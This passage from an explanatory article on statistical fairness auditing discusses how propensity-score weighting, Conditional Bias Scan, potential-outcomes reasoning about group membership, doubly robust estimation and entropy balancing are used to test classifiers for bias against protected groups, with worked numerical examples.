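In the second row, the men who got positive decisions have attributes more typical of women, so the women's negative decisions look harder to justify. (The article says that the weighted male rate rises here, but this is a misprint, as it falls from 3/8 to 3/23.) In the last row, the successful men have attributes that no woman has, so they drop out of the comparison. The three remaining men all got negative decisions, so the result now suggests that women were favored.

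Such a measure is also sensitive to single decisions. If one of the seven women in the example had received a different decision, the risk difference would have changed by 0.14. The standard error of the original 0.196 is about 0.25, so we can't tell from these 15 neighbors whether anyone discriminated against this particular woman. Most of the article's results are averages over many people, which are more informative.

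The first data set was Adult, a standard collection of 48,842 census records. The protected group was women, and the "positive decision" was an income above $50,000. Qureshi and colleagues based the weights on marital status, age, occupation and weekly hours, which were related to both sex and income. They excluded household role because it nearly revealed a person's sex. Women appeared to face more discrimination than men, but the weighted risk difference was generally lower than the unweighted one, so the unweighted measure had overstated the problem.

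To find out which women were most affected, they fitted a regression tree, a model that repeatedly splits people into subgroups with different average results. The average weighted risk difference was 20.2 points against women who were unmarried or living apart from their husbands, and 27.4 points against the women in that group who had clerical jobs. For other married women, it was 1.2 points in their favor. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that such patterns could serve as evidence in court. That seems too strong, because a person's income reflects their own choices and those of several employers, so no single decision-maker could be held responsible for it.

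The second data set, Crime, covers 1,994 American communities. Black-majority communities were the protected group, a high rate of violent crime counted as the negative decision, and the weights used 48 of the 124 recorded attributes. Here the adjustment went the other way, and the unweighted measure understated the gap. But a crime rate is even less of a decision than an income is, so the result is useful mainly as a second example of an adjusted gap that is larger than the raw one.

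Qureshi and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the cause of some of the negative decisions. In one copy of the Adult data, they changed 80% of the positive decisions to negative among divorced people. They did the same for clerical workers in a second copy and for people with bachelor's degrees in a third. Divorce and clerical work are related to sex in these data, while having a bachelor's degree is not.

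In the first two copies, the unweighted risk difference barely changed, but the weighted one fell, especially for people with high propensity scores. In the third, the gap between the two stayed about the same. The regression trees stopped splitting on sex once they had split on divorce or clerical work, which correctly showed that that attribute had caused the new negative decisions.

In this test, Qureshi and colleagues planted discrimination against divorced people, clerical workers and graduates, regardless of sex. The results show that reweighting can avoid attributing a pattern to sex when it has another cause. They don't show how reliably the method would find discrimination against women, because the test didn't include any.

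### What changes when the decision-maker is a classifier

None of these studies audited a classifier. In Oakland, no later event could show whether a driver had deserved a citation, so Ridgeway could only compare citation rates among similar stops. An auditor can check a classifier's arrest predictions against later arrests, and so can also test for separation and sufficiency, as Conditional Bias Scan does.

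Situation testing needs pairs of human testers, and each pair can apply for only a limited number of jobs. But an auditor can often query a classifier thousands of times with the same record, changing one attribute each time, to see when the recommendation changes. These queries show how the classifier uses its inputs, but checking whether its predictions are equally accurate for both groups requires data on real people and their outcomes.

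Unlike police officers, a classifier also usually gives the same score whenever the inputs are the same. If group membership isn't an input and the auditor holds every input equal, the two groups' scores must match, so comparing predictions would show no gap, however inaccurate the classifier was for one group. The auditor could still find a gap by comparing outcomes among people with the same score.

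## What does the reference expectation measure, and is it causal?

In the arrest example, the classifier flagged 45% of the protected group, and the null expectation is 40%. As a description of the data, the 40% is the flag rate of non-protected people, reweighted to have the same mix of prior records as the protected group. Interpreting it as the rate at which the classifier would have flagged these same 400 protected people if they hadn't belonged to the protected group is a causal claim, which needs assumptions that the data can't confirm.

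### Potential outcomes

Statisticians express causal claims of this kind with *potential outcomes*. Each person has two: I(1) is the event if they belong to the protected group, and I(0) is the event if they don't. In the example, each equals 1 if the classifier would flag the person in that case and 0 if it wouldn't. The effect of membership on one person is I(1) − I(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because the data show only I(1) for protected people and only I(0) for everyone else.

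An auditor can still try to estimate an average. The ATT is the average effect on the protected group:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[I(1)-I(0) \mid A=1] = \mathbb{E}[I(1) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[I(0) \mid A=1]$$

The first term is the protected group's actual flag rate, 45%. The auditor has to get the second term from other people's results:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[I(0) \mid A=1] &= \sum_x \Pr(X=x \mid A=1)\; \mathbb{E}[I(0) \mid X=x, A=1] && (1)\\
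&= \sum_x \Pr(X=x \mid A=1)\; \mathbb{E}[I(0) \mid X=x, A=0] && (2)\\
&= \sum_x \Pr(X=x \mid A=1)\; \mathbb{E}[I \mid X=x, A=0] && (3)\\
&= \frac{\mathbb{E}[w(X)\, I \mid A=0]}{\mathbb{E}[w(X) \mid A=0]}, \qquad w(x)=\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} && (4)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 1 is an arithmetic step that groups protected people by their covariates and averages over the categories. In the example, the two unknown rates get weights of 75% and 25%.

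Line 2 depends on ignorability, which here means the auditor assumes that if the 300 protected people with a record had not been protected, they would have been flagged at the same rate as the 200 non-protected people with a record. It also depends on positivity, which requires that some non-protected people have the same covariates as the protected people, because otherwise the auditor has no flag rate to use.

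Line 3 replaces I(0) with I, because a non-protected person's observed I is their I(0). Line 4 rewrites the sum as a weighted mean, using the ratio of shares that gave the inverse-odds weight.

The assumption in line 2 concerns only I(0), so the auditor doesn't need to assume anything about how non-protected people would fare as members of the protected group. Li and colleagues assume ignorability for both potential outcomes, which is needed to estimate the average effect on everyone.

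Line 3 is also the original formula for the null expectation. An auditor who starts there needs positivity, but not ignorability or potential outcomes. The answer is 40% either way, so the auditor cannot tell from the calculation which claim is justified.

The notation I(0) also requires two assumptions. The first is that a person's result doesn't depend on anyone else's group membership. This holds for a classifier that scores each record separately, but not for one that flags the 100 highest scores. The second, which is harder to meet, is that "not belonging to the protected group" has a single meaning.

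### Which people the average covers

Averaging the 6-point and 2-point gaps over three mixes of records gave 5, 4 and 3.3 points. *Overlap weights*, which Li and colleagues introduced, give a fourth mix. Each protected person gets a weight of 1−e and each non-protected person a weight of e. Both groups then count as 120 people with a record and 80 without, so the gap is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2, or 4.4 points.

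| Target population | Adjusted gap | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 5.0 points | How much more often does the classifier flag protected people than it would if it treated them like the others? |
| Non-protected group | 3.3 points | How much more often would it flag the others if it treated them like protected people? |
| Everyone | 4.0 points | How far apart would the flag rates be if it treated everyone like protected people, or everyone like the others? |
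| Overlap population | 4.4 points | How large is the gap among people whose records are common in both groups? |

The first row suits most audits because they start from a concern about the protected group. The third row compares two hypothetical arrangements, neither of which anyone proposes as a reform. Li and colleagues make a similar complaint about medical research, where the average effect on everyone is the effect of switching every patient from one treatment to the other.

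An auditor might choose overlap weights for their precision. If individual results vary equally in both groups, they give the smallest variance of any weights in Li and colleagues' scheme. In the arrest example, they increase the variance of the gap by 20%, compared with 31% for inverse-odds weights. That reduction is modest, and the gap in the overlap population is less natural to ask about. The overlap population also depends on how the auditor collected the data. With 800 protected people instead of 400 and the same mix of records, the overlap gap would fall to 4.1 points, while the protected group's gap would still be 5.

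The saving can be much larger. Li and Li (2022), in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, compared the medical spending of 9,830 white and 1,446 Asian Americans with similar health:

| Weights | White minus Asian spending | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,764 | $225 |
| Everyone | $2,167 | $1,046 |
| White group (ATT weights) | $2,310 | $1,054 |
| Overlap | $1,227 | $220 |

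Li and Li conclude that estimates may be sensitive to the choice of target population. But their estimates also differ partly because the weighting failed to balance the groups. After ATT weighting, some health measures still differed between the groups by nearly a standard deviation, so $2,310 is a poor estimate of the difference in the ATT target population. Li and Li reweighted a small Asian sample to resemble a large white one. An audit with Asian patients as the protected group would reweight the white sample to resemble the Asian one, and would probably find counterparts more easily.

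### The descriptive reading

On the descriptive reading, the adjusted gap is a comparison at equal covariates and says nothing about causes. Li, Zaslavsky and Landrum (2013), in *Propensity Score Weighting with Multilevel Data*, present propensity scores as a tool for "both descriptive and causal comparisons" and apply them to racial disparities in breast cancer screening among members of Medicare health plans. Li and Li take up that article's term for the quantity, the *average controlled difference*. At covariates x, it is

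$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[I \mid A=1, X=x] - \mathbb{E}[I \mid A=0, X=x]$$

and its average over the protected group is the adjusted gap. Li and Li point out that the propensity score's ability to balance covariates doesn't involve potential outcomes, so a researcher can use it to compare groups that nobody could assign people to. They drop ignorability and keep positivity. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) takes the same view of racial comparisons, provided that researchers state which population they average over and how to interpret the result.

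If an auditor later learned that protected people with a record had more arrests per person than non-protected people with a record, the estimate of the ATT would be wrong. It would still be true that the classifier flags protected people 5 points more often, on average, than non-protected people with the same record status, but this descriptive finding would look less like bias.

Conditional Bias Scan needs only the descriptive reading, because its null hypothesis concerns only how the recorded quantities are distributed and can be false whatever the cause. Boxer and colleagues do use causal vocabulary in their 2023 text. They call membership in the protected group the "treatment", in quotation marks, and say that estimates made with these weights can be interpreted as the ATT under positivity and strong ignorability. But they also say that their method adapts less easily to counterfactual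 definitions of fairness, which concern whether a decision would change if the person belonged to another group.

The causal reading is also awkward for some of the criteria. In a sufficiency audit, the event is the outcome, so I(0) would be whether someone in the protected group would have been arrested if they had not been in that group. The answer depends on that person's life and on the police, and may have nothing to do with the classifier. The finding that bears on how to use the score is the descriptive one, that the same score goes with different arrest rates in the two groups.

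Separation has a related problem because it holds the outcome fixed. If group membership affects who gets arrested, the outcome is partly a result of the supposed treatment, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect.

### Can group membership be a treatment?

Many people still want the causal claim. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds a causal notion of discrimination in field experiments on hiring, in several fairness criteria for algorithms and in United States law. The computer scientist Judea Pearl endorsed a version of this notion, quoted in the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), that depends on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

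The classic objection comes from Paul Holland, who worked with the same potential outcomes framework. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets it out and then argues that it doesn't go far enough. A treatment is something that could happen or not happen to the same person. Holland held that for an attribute like race to change, the person would have to change "in some way and no longer be the same unit". On this view, I(0) does not exist for a protected person.

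A second difficulty is that if the treatment begins at birth, nearly everything else about a person comes after it. Kohler-Hausmann's example is the comedian Eddie Murphy, who put on white makeup in a 1984 television sketch to see how New York would treat a white man. If Murphy had been white from birth, his life would have been different by the age of 23, perhaps including his education, speech and humor. In the arrest example, a member of the protected group might have no prior record if they had grown up outside the group. Part of the 16.7-point difference that records explain would then also be an effect of membership, so the 5-point adjusted gap wouldn't be the whole effect.

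This rules out one causal claim, but few audits need to make it. An auditor wants to know how the classifier treats people as they are when it scores them, not how a lifetime in the protected group affected their records.

In reply, several writers try to keep some kind of causal claim. In *Is race a cause?*, Marcellesi (2013) argues that two premises of the argument against race as a cause are false, and that explaining racial discrimination requires treating race as a cause. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes, accept that there are "no reasonable hypothetical interventions on race". They instead consider interventions on circumstances such as income, and ask how much of a racial gap would remain if those circumstances were equal.

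The arrest example allows such a calculation. Suppose a policy reduced the share of protected people with a record from three quarters to one third, and the classifier still flagged 56% of those with a record and 12% of those without. The protected group's flag rate would fall from 45% to 26.7%, leaving a gap of 3.3 points. This calculation avoids having to imagine changing someone's race, but it predicts the effect of a policy on records, which doesn't answer an auditor's question about the classifier.

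### Perceived membership

In the most influential reply, James Greiner and Donald Rubin (a co-author of the original propensity score article) proposed in 2011 to define the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of a person's race, rather than race itself. Kohler-Hausmann explains that this deals with both difficulties. A researcher can vary what an employer perceives by changing the name on an application. The researcher can also legitimately hold the applicant's education and record equal, because they come before the treatment, which begins when the employer reads the name.

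This suits the Oakland traffic stops, where an officer could see the driver, but a classifier has only its inputs. If group membership is one of them, "perceived membership" means the value of that input. If it isn't, the classifier can't use membership directly, and perceived membership has no effect unless we treat other inputs as a way of perceiving it.

Suppose the classifier in the arrest example also uses a person's address but has no group label, and one district is heavily policed. It flags 80% of people who have a record and live in the district, 40% of people with only one of these, and nobody with neither. Within each category, other inputs unrelated to group determine who is flagged.

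| | Protected people living in the district | Others living in the district | Protected flag rate | Other flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior record | 120 of 300 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 56% | 50% |
| No prior record | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 12% | 10% |

These are the same flag rates as in the original example, so an auditor who reweights on prior record alone again finds an adjusted gap of 5 points. The descriptive claim is true, but the classifier never uses group membership, so the effect of perceived membership is zero, and so is the ATT in this sense. The adjusted gap differs from this ATT because ignorability fails. The groups differ in where they live as well as in their records, and address affects the flag.

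Whether the district is a separate cause depends on what group membership consists of. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a bundle of components, some of which a researcher can manipulate. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists three main responses to the problem: their proposal, perceived race, and the rejection of counterfactual methods. If segregation makes living in the district one of the components, the 5-point gap is an effect of part of group membership. An auditor who claims this has to name the component.

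### Can an auditor separate the group from its attributes?

Kohler-Hausmann rejects the counterfactual approach even when manipulation is possible. An experiment that changes only a name or skin color treats race as nothing more than those signs. If racial categories are the product of slavery, segregation and other institutions, as most academics say they believe, then they also affect how people interpret everything else about a person. So two applicants of different races with identical records are not otherwise identical in the sense the model requires.

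Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this to the assumption that each cause in a model can change while the others stay the same. Their first example is estimating the effect of being Catholic while holding belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass fixed. Individual Catholics vary in both, but such beliefs and practices are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it is unclear what would be left to measure.

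Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see the same problem in a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal analysis separates a direct effect of sex from an indirect effect through choice of department. They reply that men's greater tendency to apply to mathematics is part of what sex means as a social category, so the two effects aren't independent mechanisms. They say researchers make the same mistake when they "adjust for" attributes correlated with a group.

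That last point also applies to descriptive audits, though it is a less serious problem there. The flag rates of protected and non-protected people with the same record are well defined whatever a racial group is. But the auditor can't treat the 16.7 explained points as free of bias merely because a covariate accounts for them, or call the remaining 5 points the effect of the group alone. Kohler-Hausmann allows for this distinction, noting that the claim to have found a treatment effect of race is "in no way a logical entailment" of the experimental method. On this view, an adequate account of discrimination would have to explain what the category consists of and what fairness requires in the setting. That would help an auditor choose covariates and interpret a gap, but it couldn't show how often a particular classifier flags members of each group.

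The choice of reading also has legal consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with *disparate treatment*, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group. As the district example shows, an adjusted gap doesn't establish disparate treatment. It is better suited to *disparate impact*, where a practice that appears neutral disadvantages one group. In their 2026 abstract, Boxer and colleagues describe their target as biases that may lead to disparate impact.

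### Switching the group label

If a classifier does take group membership as an input, an auditor can test its direct use without a reference group. The auditor submits each protected person's data twice, once unchanged and once with the group label switched. The two results are I(1) and I(0) for a precisely defined treatment, so the test requires neither ignorability nor positivity. If the label alone caused the original gaps, 56% against 50% for people with a record and 12% against 10% for those without, switching it would remove 18 flags from protected people with a record and 2 from those without. That is 20 fewer flags among 400 protected people, the same 5-point difference that reweighting finds.

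In the district example, the classifier has no label to switch, and adding one would change nothing. The test would therefore find no effect, while reweighting on prior record would still find a 5-point difference. Both results are correct, because the label has no direct influence but the classifier still flags protected people more often than others with the same record.

To catch such cases, an auditor can switch proxies as well. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, resets the protected attributes and a list of proxies to the values of an advantaged group, then scores the person again. The method identified biased decisions in census income data with an accuracy of 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes when these same values are reset, so the result mainly shows that large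 changes in score tend to change decisions.

Barach acknowledges that the test misses proxies that aren't on the list. Even after Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the disadvantaged groups still received favorable decisions at a rate below legal parity with the advantaged groups, because the attributes that counted as merit were correlated with the protected ones.

Switching a proxy also measures something different from reweighting. If the auditor changed everyone's address to one outside the district, the classifier would flag 60 fewer protected people, three times the 20 extra flags in the adjusted gap. It would also flag 60 fewer non-protected people. The switch measures the district's whole contribution to people's results, while the adjusted gap measures only how much more the district contributes for the protected group than for others with the same records.

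An auditor with access to the classifier can therefore learn more by running the label test and also computing the adjusted gap. If the label test shows no effect but the adjusted gap is 5 points, this suggests that the gap comes from an input the auditor hasn't held equal. Adding the district to the covariates would bring the gap to zero and identify the address as its source.

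## How is the expectation estimated and checked?

In Conditional Bias Scan, Boxer and colleagues use two models to estimate each protected person's expectation. One predicts group membership and supplies the weights. The other, the outcome model, predicts the event.

### The estimation step

The 2023 text gives this procedure:

1. Fit a model to everyone in the data that estimates the propensity score, e(X).
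2. Give each non-protected person the inverse-odds weight, e(X)/(1−e(X)).
3. Using these weights, fit an outcome model to the non-protected people alone that predicts the event I from C and X.
4. Enter each protected person's own C and X into the outcome model. The prediction is that person's expectation, $\hat{I}_i$.

The procedure never uses the protected people's own events, so a classifier's bias against them can't leak into the expectation.

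Boxer and colleagues fit both models by logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of a yes, log(p/(1−p)), equal a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of the inputs. For a sufficiency audit of scores, where the outcome model predicts Y from P and X, they first convert P to log-odds. If the classifier's scores are accurate, the log-odds of the outcome equal the log-odds of the score, and the model can represent this exactly, which it couldn't do if P itself were the input.

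In a separation audit of scores, the event is P, a number between 0 and 1, but logistic regression normally takes a yes/no label. Boxer and colleagues therefore turn each non-protected person into two records with the same C and X. One is labeled 1 with weight wP, and the other is labeled 0 with weight w(1−P), where w is the person's inverse-odds weight. For example, someone with a weight of 1.5 and a score of 0.7 becomes a record labeled 1 with weight 1.05 and a record labeled 0 with weight 0.45.

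The two weights add up to the original 1.5, so nobody gains influence. If a second person has the same covariates and weight but a score of 0.3, the four records contain 1.5 units of "yes" and 1.5 of "no", and the best prediction for people with those covariates is 0.5, the average of the two scores. An ordinary linear regression also estimates the average, but it can predict scores below 0 or above 1. An auditor who wants a standard error has to keep the software from counting 600 people as 1,200, since each person has two records.

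### What the weights add

If the outcome model has the right form, weighting the people used to fit it is redundant, because the model already adjusts for the covariates. Słoczyński, Uysal and Wooldridge (2022), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, show that in large samples a correct outcome model gives the right answer with or without weights, as long as the weights depend only on the model's inputs. In smaller samples, uneven weights make the estimate less precise.

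The weights help when the model is wrong, because they make it fit best where the protected people are. In the example of household wealth, the unweighted straight line was badly wrong at the lowest earnings level, where most black households are. The richest white households have an inverse-odds weight of zero, so the weighted line ignores them and passes exactly through the other two points:

| Yearly earnings | Average white wealth | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
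|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | −$5,000 | $30,000 |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $130,000 | $60,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | $265,000 | $90,000 |

The weighted line is off by $210,000 at the top, but no black households are there, so the error doesn't affect their predictions. Its average prediction for black households is $37,500, which is the correct null expectation.

### When one correct model is enough

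Boxer and colleagues warn that their expectations are accurate only if both models are well specified, meaning that each has a form that can match the truth. For the average over the whole protected group, this is stricter than necessary. Let ĝ(C, X) be the outcome model's prediction. A weighted logistic regression with an intercept always satisfies

$$\sum_{i:\,A_i=0} w_i\,\big(I_i-\hat g(C_i,X_i)\big)=0$$

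because otherwise the software could improve the fit by moving the intercept. The weighted average prediction for non-protected people therefore equals their weighted average event. If the weights also match the groups on C and X, the average prediction is the same for protected people as for the weighted non-protected people. So the average of the $\hat{I}_i$ equals the weighted average event, which is the null expectation, even if ĝ has the wrong form.

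The average is also right if ĝ is right and the weights are wrong, for the reason given above. The estimate is therefore doubly robust. Słoczyński and colleagues prove this for program eligibility, but the steps are the same with group membership in its place. Their result also covers fractional outcomes, so it applies to the two-record method.

Not every pair of models has this property. Gabriel, Sachs and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse probability of treatment weighting with generalized linear outcome models*, object to a growing belief among applied researchers that combining weights with an outcome model is always doubly robust. They simulated 2,000 data sets of 2,000 people each and estimated the average effect of a treatment on everyone:

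| Outcome model | Weights | Error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, wrong | Right | 0.0% |
| Logistic, right | Wrong | 0.0% |
| Logistic, wrong | Wrong | 96.3% |
| Log-binomial, wrong | Right | −33.6% |

The last model predicts the logarithm of the probability instead of the log-odds. Its fitting procedure doesn't force the weighted errors to sum to zero, so correct weights can't make up for errors in the model.

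The same caution applies to random forests, which Boxer and colleagues mention as an alternative to logistic regression. A random forest averages many decision trees, and its weighted errors need not cancel. Boxer and colleagues suggest following it with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the forest's output. This should make the weighted errors cancel if the auditor uses the same weights to fit the curve.

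### Why a correct average isn't enough

Because Conditional Bias Scan searches for subgroups, the individual expectations have to be right as well. Suppose an auditor in the arrest example has the correct weights but leaves prior record out of the outcome model. The model then predicts 40% for everyone:

| | Actual flag rate | Correct expectation | Model's expectation | Correct gap | Apparent gap |
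|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior record | 56% | 50% | 40% | 6 points | 16 points |
| No prior record | 12% | 10% | 40% | 2 points | −28 points |
| Whole protected group | 45% | 40% | 40% | 5 points | 5 points |

The overall gap is still correct, but a subgroup search would show a large bias against people with a record and a larger one in favor of people without one. Both apparent biases are mostly errors in the model.

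A model that includes every covariate can still be wrong for people with a particular combination of attributes. For each yes/no covariate in a weighted logistic regression, the weighted errors also add up to zero among the people who have that attribute. With correct weights, the expectation is therefore right on average for protected people with a record and for protected people under 25. But it may be wrong on average for protected people under 25 with a record, unless the model includes a term for that combination.

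Suppose the protected group has 100 people in each of four categories, and the classifier treats both groups identically. A weighted logistic regression on record and age, without a term for the combination, gives these expectations:

| | Actual flag rate, both groups | Expectation | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 5.4% | 4.6 points |
| Record only | 20% | 24.6% | −4.6 points |
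| Under 25 only | 20% | 24.6% | −4.6 points |
| Both | 70% | 65.4% | 4.6 points |

The gaps cancel among people with a record, among young people and in the whole group, but the classifier still appears biased against young people with a record. Collecting more data wouldn't remove this error. This is a serious weakness for a method meant to find bias at the intersection of several attributes. An auditor can add terms for combinations of covariates, but when there are many covariates, there are too many combinations to include them all.

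The warning about needing two correct models isn't quite right for individuals either. Their estimates need a correct outcome model, but the weights can then be wrong. Boxer and colleagues' simulations don't test this reliance on the outcome model much, because they generated each person's log-odds of the outcome by adding separate contributions from each attribute, plus random variation. A logistic regression without terms for combinations of attributes suits such data well.

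### Balancing the conditioning variable

The argument for double robustness requires weights that match the groups on C as well as X, but the 2023 procedure estimates the weights from X alone. The resulting problem follows from Bayes' rule and the published steps, but Boxer and colleagues don't list it among the method's limitations.

Suppose that 60% of protected people with a record and 20% of those without are later arrested, compared with 40% and 20% of other people. An auditor who wants to compare false positive rates looks only at people with no later arrest:

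| No later arrest | Protected | Others | Others, weights from X alone | Others, weights from X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior record | 120 (60%) | 120 (27%) | 180 (69%) | 120 (60%) |
| No prior record | 80 (40%) | 320 (73%) | 80 (31%) | 80 (40%) |

The usual weights of 1.5 and 0.25 match the groups when everyone is included. But a later arrest removes more protected people with a record than their counterparts, so the same weights give too many people with a record among those who remain. The auditor needs the odds of being protected among people with the same covariates and the same C:

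$$\frac{\Pr(A=1\mid X,C)}{\Pr(A=0\mid X,C)}=\frac{e(X)}{1-e(X)}\times\frac{\Pr(C\mid X,A=1)}{\Pr(C\mid X,A=0)}$$

For people with a record and no later arrest, the weight is 1.5 × 40%/60%, or 1. For people without a record, the last factor is 80%/80%, so the weight stays at 0.25. The two kinds of weight agree only when C has the same distribution in both groups at every value of X. In a separation audit, this means that both groups have the same arrest rate among people with the same covariates.

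Suppose that, among people with no later arrest, the classifier flags 40% of those with a record and 5% of those without one in both groups, which is compatible with the flag rates in the original example. The protected group's false positive rate is then 26%, which matches the expectation from weights based on X and Y. Weights based on X alone give an expectation of 29.2%, so a fair classifier would appear to favor protected people by 3.2 points, and a real bias against them of that size would go unnoticed.

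A correct outcome model prevents this. If it predicts 40% and 5%, it gives an average of 26% whatever the weights are. But the auditor loses protection against a wrong outcome model, because the weights can no longer correct the average.

Putting C in the outcome model alone doesn't restore that protection, because at least one of the two models has to account for all the confounding by itself. Gabriel and colleagues simulated a similar mistake with two covariates that both affected treatment and outcome, putting one in the propensity model and the other in the outcome model. The estimated effect was off by 0.18 on average from a true effect of 2, and only 70.5% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect.

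To fix this when an audit covers a single value of C, such as people with no later arrest, the auditor can select those people first and then estimate the propensity score. The 2023 text instead estimates the score on everyone and then filters. When the audit covers all values of C, the auditor can add C and its combinations with the covariates to the propensity model. Neither change uses the event itself, so the auditor can still set the weights before comparing the groups.

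Pfohl and colleagues support the general principle. They build weights from the probability of group membership given the variable the evaluator wants to hold fixed, which can be the covariates, the outcome or the score. They test these variables one at a time, but applying the same rule to X and C together gives the weights above.

They also prefer to reweight the whole population, including the protected group, by the probability of membership instead of the odds. No weight can then exceed 1, which keeps a few people from dominating the result. But the benchmark then includes the protected group itself. In the arrest example, the reference rate would be 42.8% instead of 40%, and the gap would shrink from 5 points to 2.2. This is still a valid test of whether the groups differ, but it understates the size of the difference.

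### The doubly robust formula

An auditor who only needs an average can combine the two models in a formula that doesn't depend on how the outcome model was fitted. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, give it for the ATT. With the second term divided by the total weight, which their printed version omits, it is

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,A_i=1}\big(I_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)\;-\;\frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=0}w_i\,\big(I_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=0}w_i}$$

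where $n_1$ is the number of protected people. (If the audit has a conditioning variable, C belongs in both ĝ and the weights.) The first term is the gap according to the outcome model. The second measures the model's average error on non-protected people who resemble the protected group, and subtracting it corrects the first term.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same procedure: estimate the odds, estimate the average outcome in the comparison group, then combine them. In the arrest example, a wrong outcome model might ignore records and predict the overall rate of 23.3% for everyone, and wrong weights might count everyone equally:

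| Outcome model | Weights | First term | Second term | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (50% and 10%) | Right (1.5 and 0.25) | 5 points | 0 | 5 points |
| Right | Wrong (1 for everyone) | 5 points | 0 | 5 points |
| Wrong (23.3% for everyone) | Right | 21.7 points | 16.7 points | 5 points |
| Wrong | Wrong | 21.7 points | 0 | 21.7 points |

In the third row, the outcome model's predictions are badly wrong for protected people, but they are also off by 16.7 points for the reweighted non-protected people. Subtracting that error leaves the correct 5 points. In the last row, neither model includes prior records, so the result is the raw gap.

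The formula also works within a subgroup defined by covariates, if the auditor calculates both terms using only that subgroup. In the two-attribute example, the model's expectation for young people with a record was 4.6 points too low. The error was the same for non-protected people in that category, so the corrected gap is zero. An auditor can use the formula to check any subgroup the scan reports before concluding that the classifier is biased against it.

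*Variance estimation for the average treatment effects on the treated* (2022) notes that a doubly robust estimate is less precise than one from a single correct model, and that it may fail when some weights are extreme. Zhao and Percival add that if both models are wrong, combining them can make the bias worse.

Different doubly robust methods can also disagree, although they don't always. Gabriel and colleagues estimated how smoking during pregnancy affects birth weight, and got −225 grams from a weighted outcome model and −226 grams from a formula of this kind. But when Słoczyński and colleagues studied how participation in American 401(k) retirement plans affects household wealth, weighted outcome models gave a clear positive effect and the formula gave a much smaller, imprecise one. They point out that common versions of the formula use weights that don't add up to one, which can make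 the results unstable. This is a good reason to divide by the total weight.

Auditors should account for the uncertainty in the estimated weights, whichever method they use. Gabriel and colleagues found that confidence intervals that treated the weights as known were much too narrow. They recommend a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data at random and repeats the whole procedure on each, including fitting the propensity model. When at least one model was right, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.7% and 95.5% of the time.

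### Checking the weights and the outcome model

The standard check on the weights is balance, which is how closely the reweighted non-protected group matches the protected group. The auditor compares the groups' averages on each covariate, as Ridgeway did for the Oakland traffic stops. The comparison should also include important combinations of covariates, and it has to use the same people as the audit. In the false positive rate example, weights from X alone pass this check in the full data and fail it only among people with no later arrest.

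If the groups don't match, researchers usually make the propensity model more complex and check again. Zhao and Percival note that this cycle may never reach a satisfactory result. Even when it does, balance on the recorded attributes that the auditor checked doesn't guarantee balance on the others.

The outcome model needs a separate check, because checking balance doesn't test its predictions. The auditor can set aside some non-protected people before fitting the model, predict their events and compare the predictions with what happened. The auditor can't use protected people for this check, because a difference between their events and the predictions might be the bias that the audit is meant to detect.

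One such check is for *calibration*, meaning that events happen as often as predicted. The auditor sorts the people set aside into, say, ten bins by predicted probability and compares the weighted average prediction in each bin with the weighted event rate. But a model can pass this test and still be useless for finding subgroups. The model that predicted 40% for everyone in the arrest example is perfectly calibrated, because the weighted flag rate is 40%. The error shows up only when the auditor checks people with and without a record separately. Calibration checks should therefore cover the kinds of subgroups the scan can report, including intersections.

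Boxer and colleagues encourage users to check the expectations and to use doubly robust or calibration methods if necessary. For their own audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, they cite checks they don't specify and note that their results agree with earlier research. This agreement is reassuring about the averages for whole groups, such as black defendants, but it is weaker evidence about the expectations for smaller subgroups, which earlier studies mostly hadn't examined.

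### Choosing weights that balance by construction

*Entropy balancing*, which Jens Hainmueller proposed in 2011, avoids the cycle of fitting and checking. The auditor lists the features that must match, $c_1(X), c_2(X), \dots$, such as the share of people with a record, and a computer finds the most even weights that match them exactly. In mathematical terms, it minimizes

$$\sum_{i:\,A_i=0} w_i\log w_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i:\,A_i=0} w_i\,c_j(X_i)=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,A_i=1}c_j(X_i),\qquad \sum_{i:\,A_i=0} w_i=1,\quad w_i>0$$

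with one matching condition for each feature. In the arrest example, people with a record must have 75% of the total weight. The most even way to arrange this is to give each of the 200 people with a record 0.75/200 and each of the 400 others 0.25/400. The first weight is six times the second, just as 1.5 is six times 0.25, so the expectation is again 40%.

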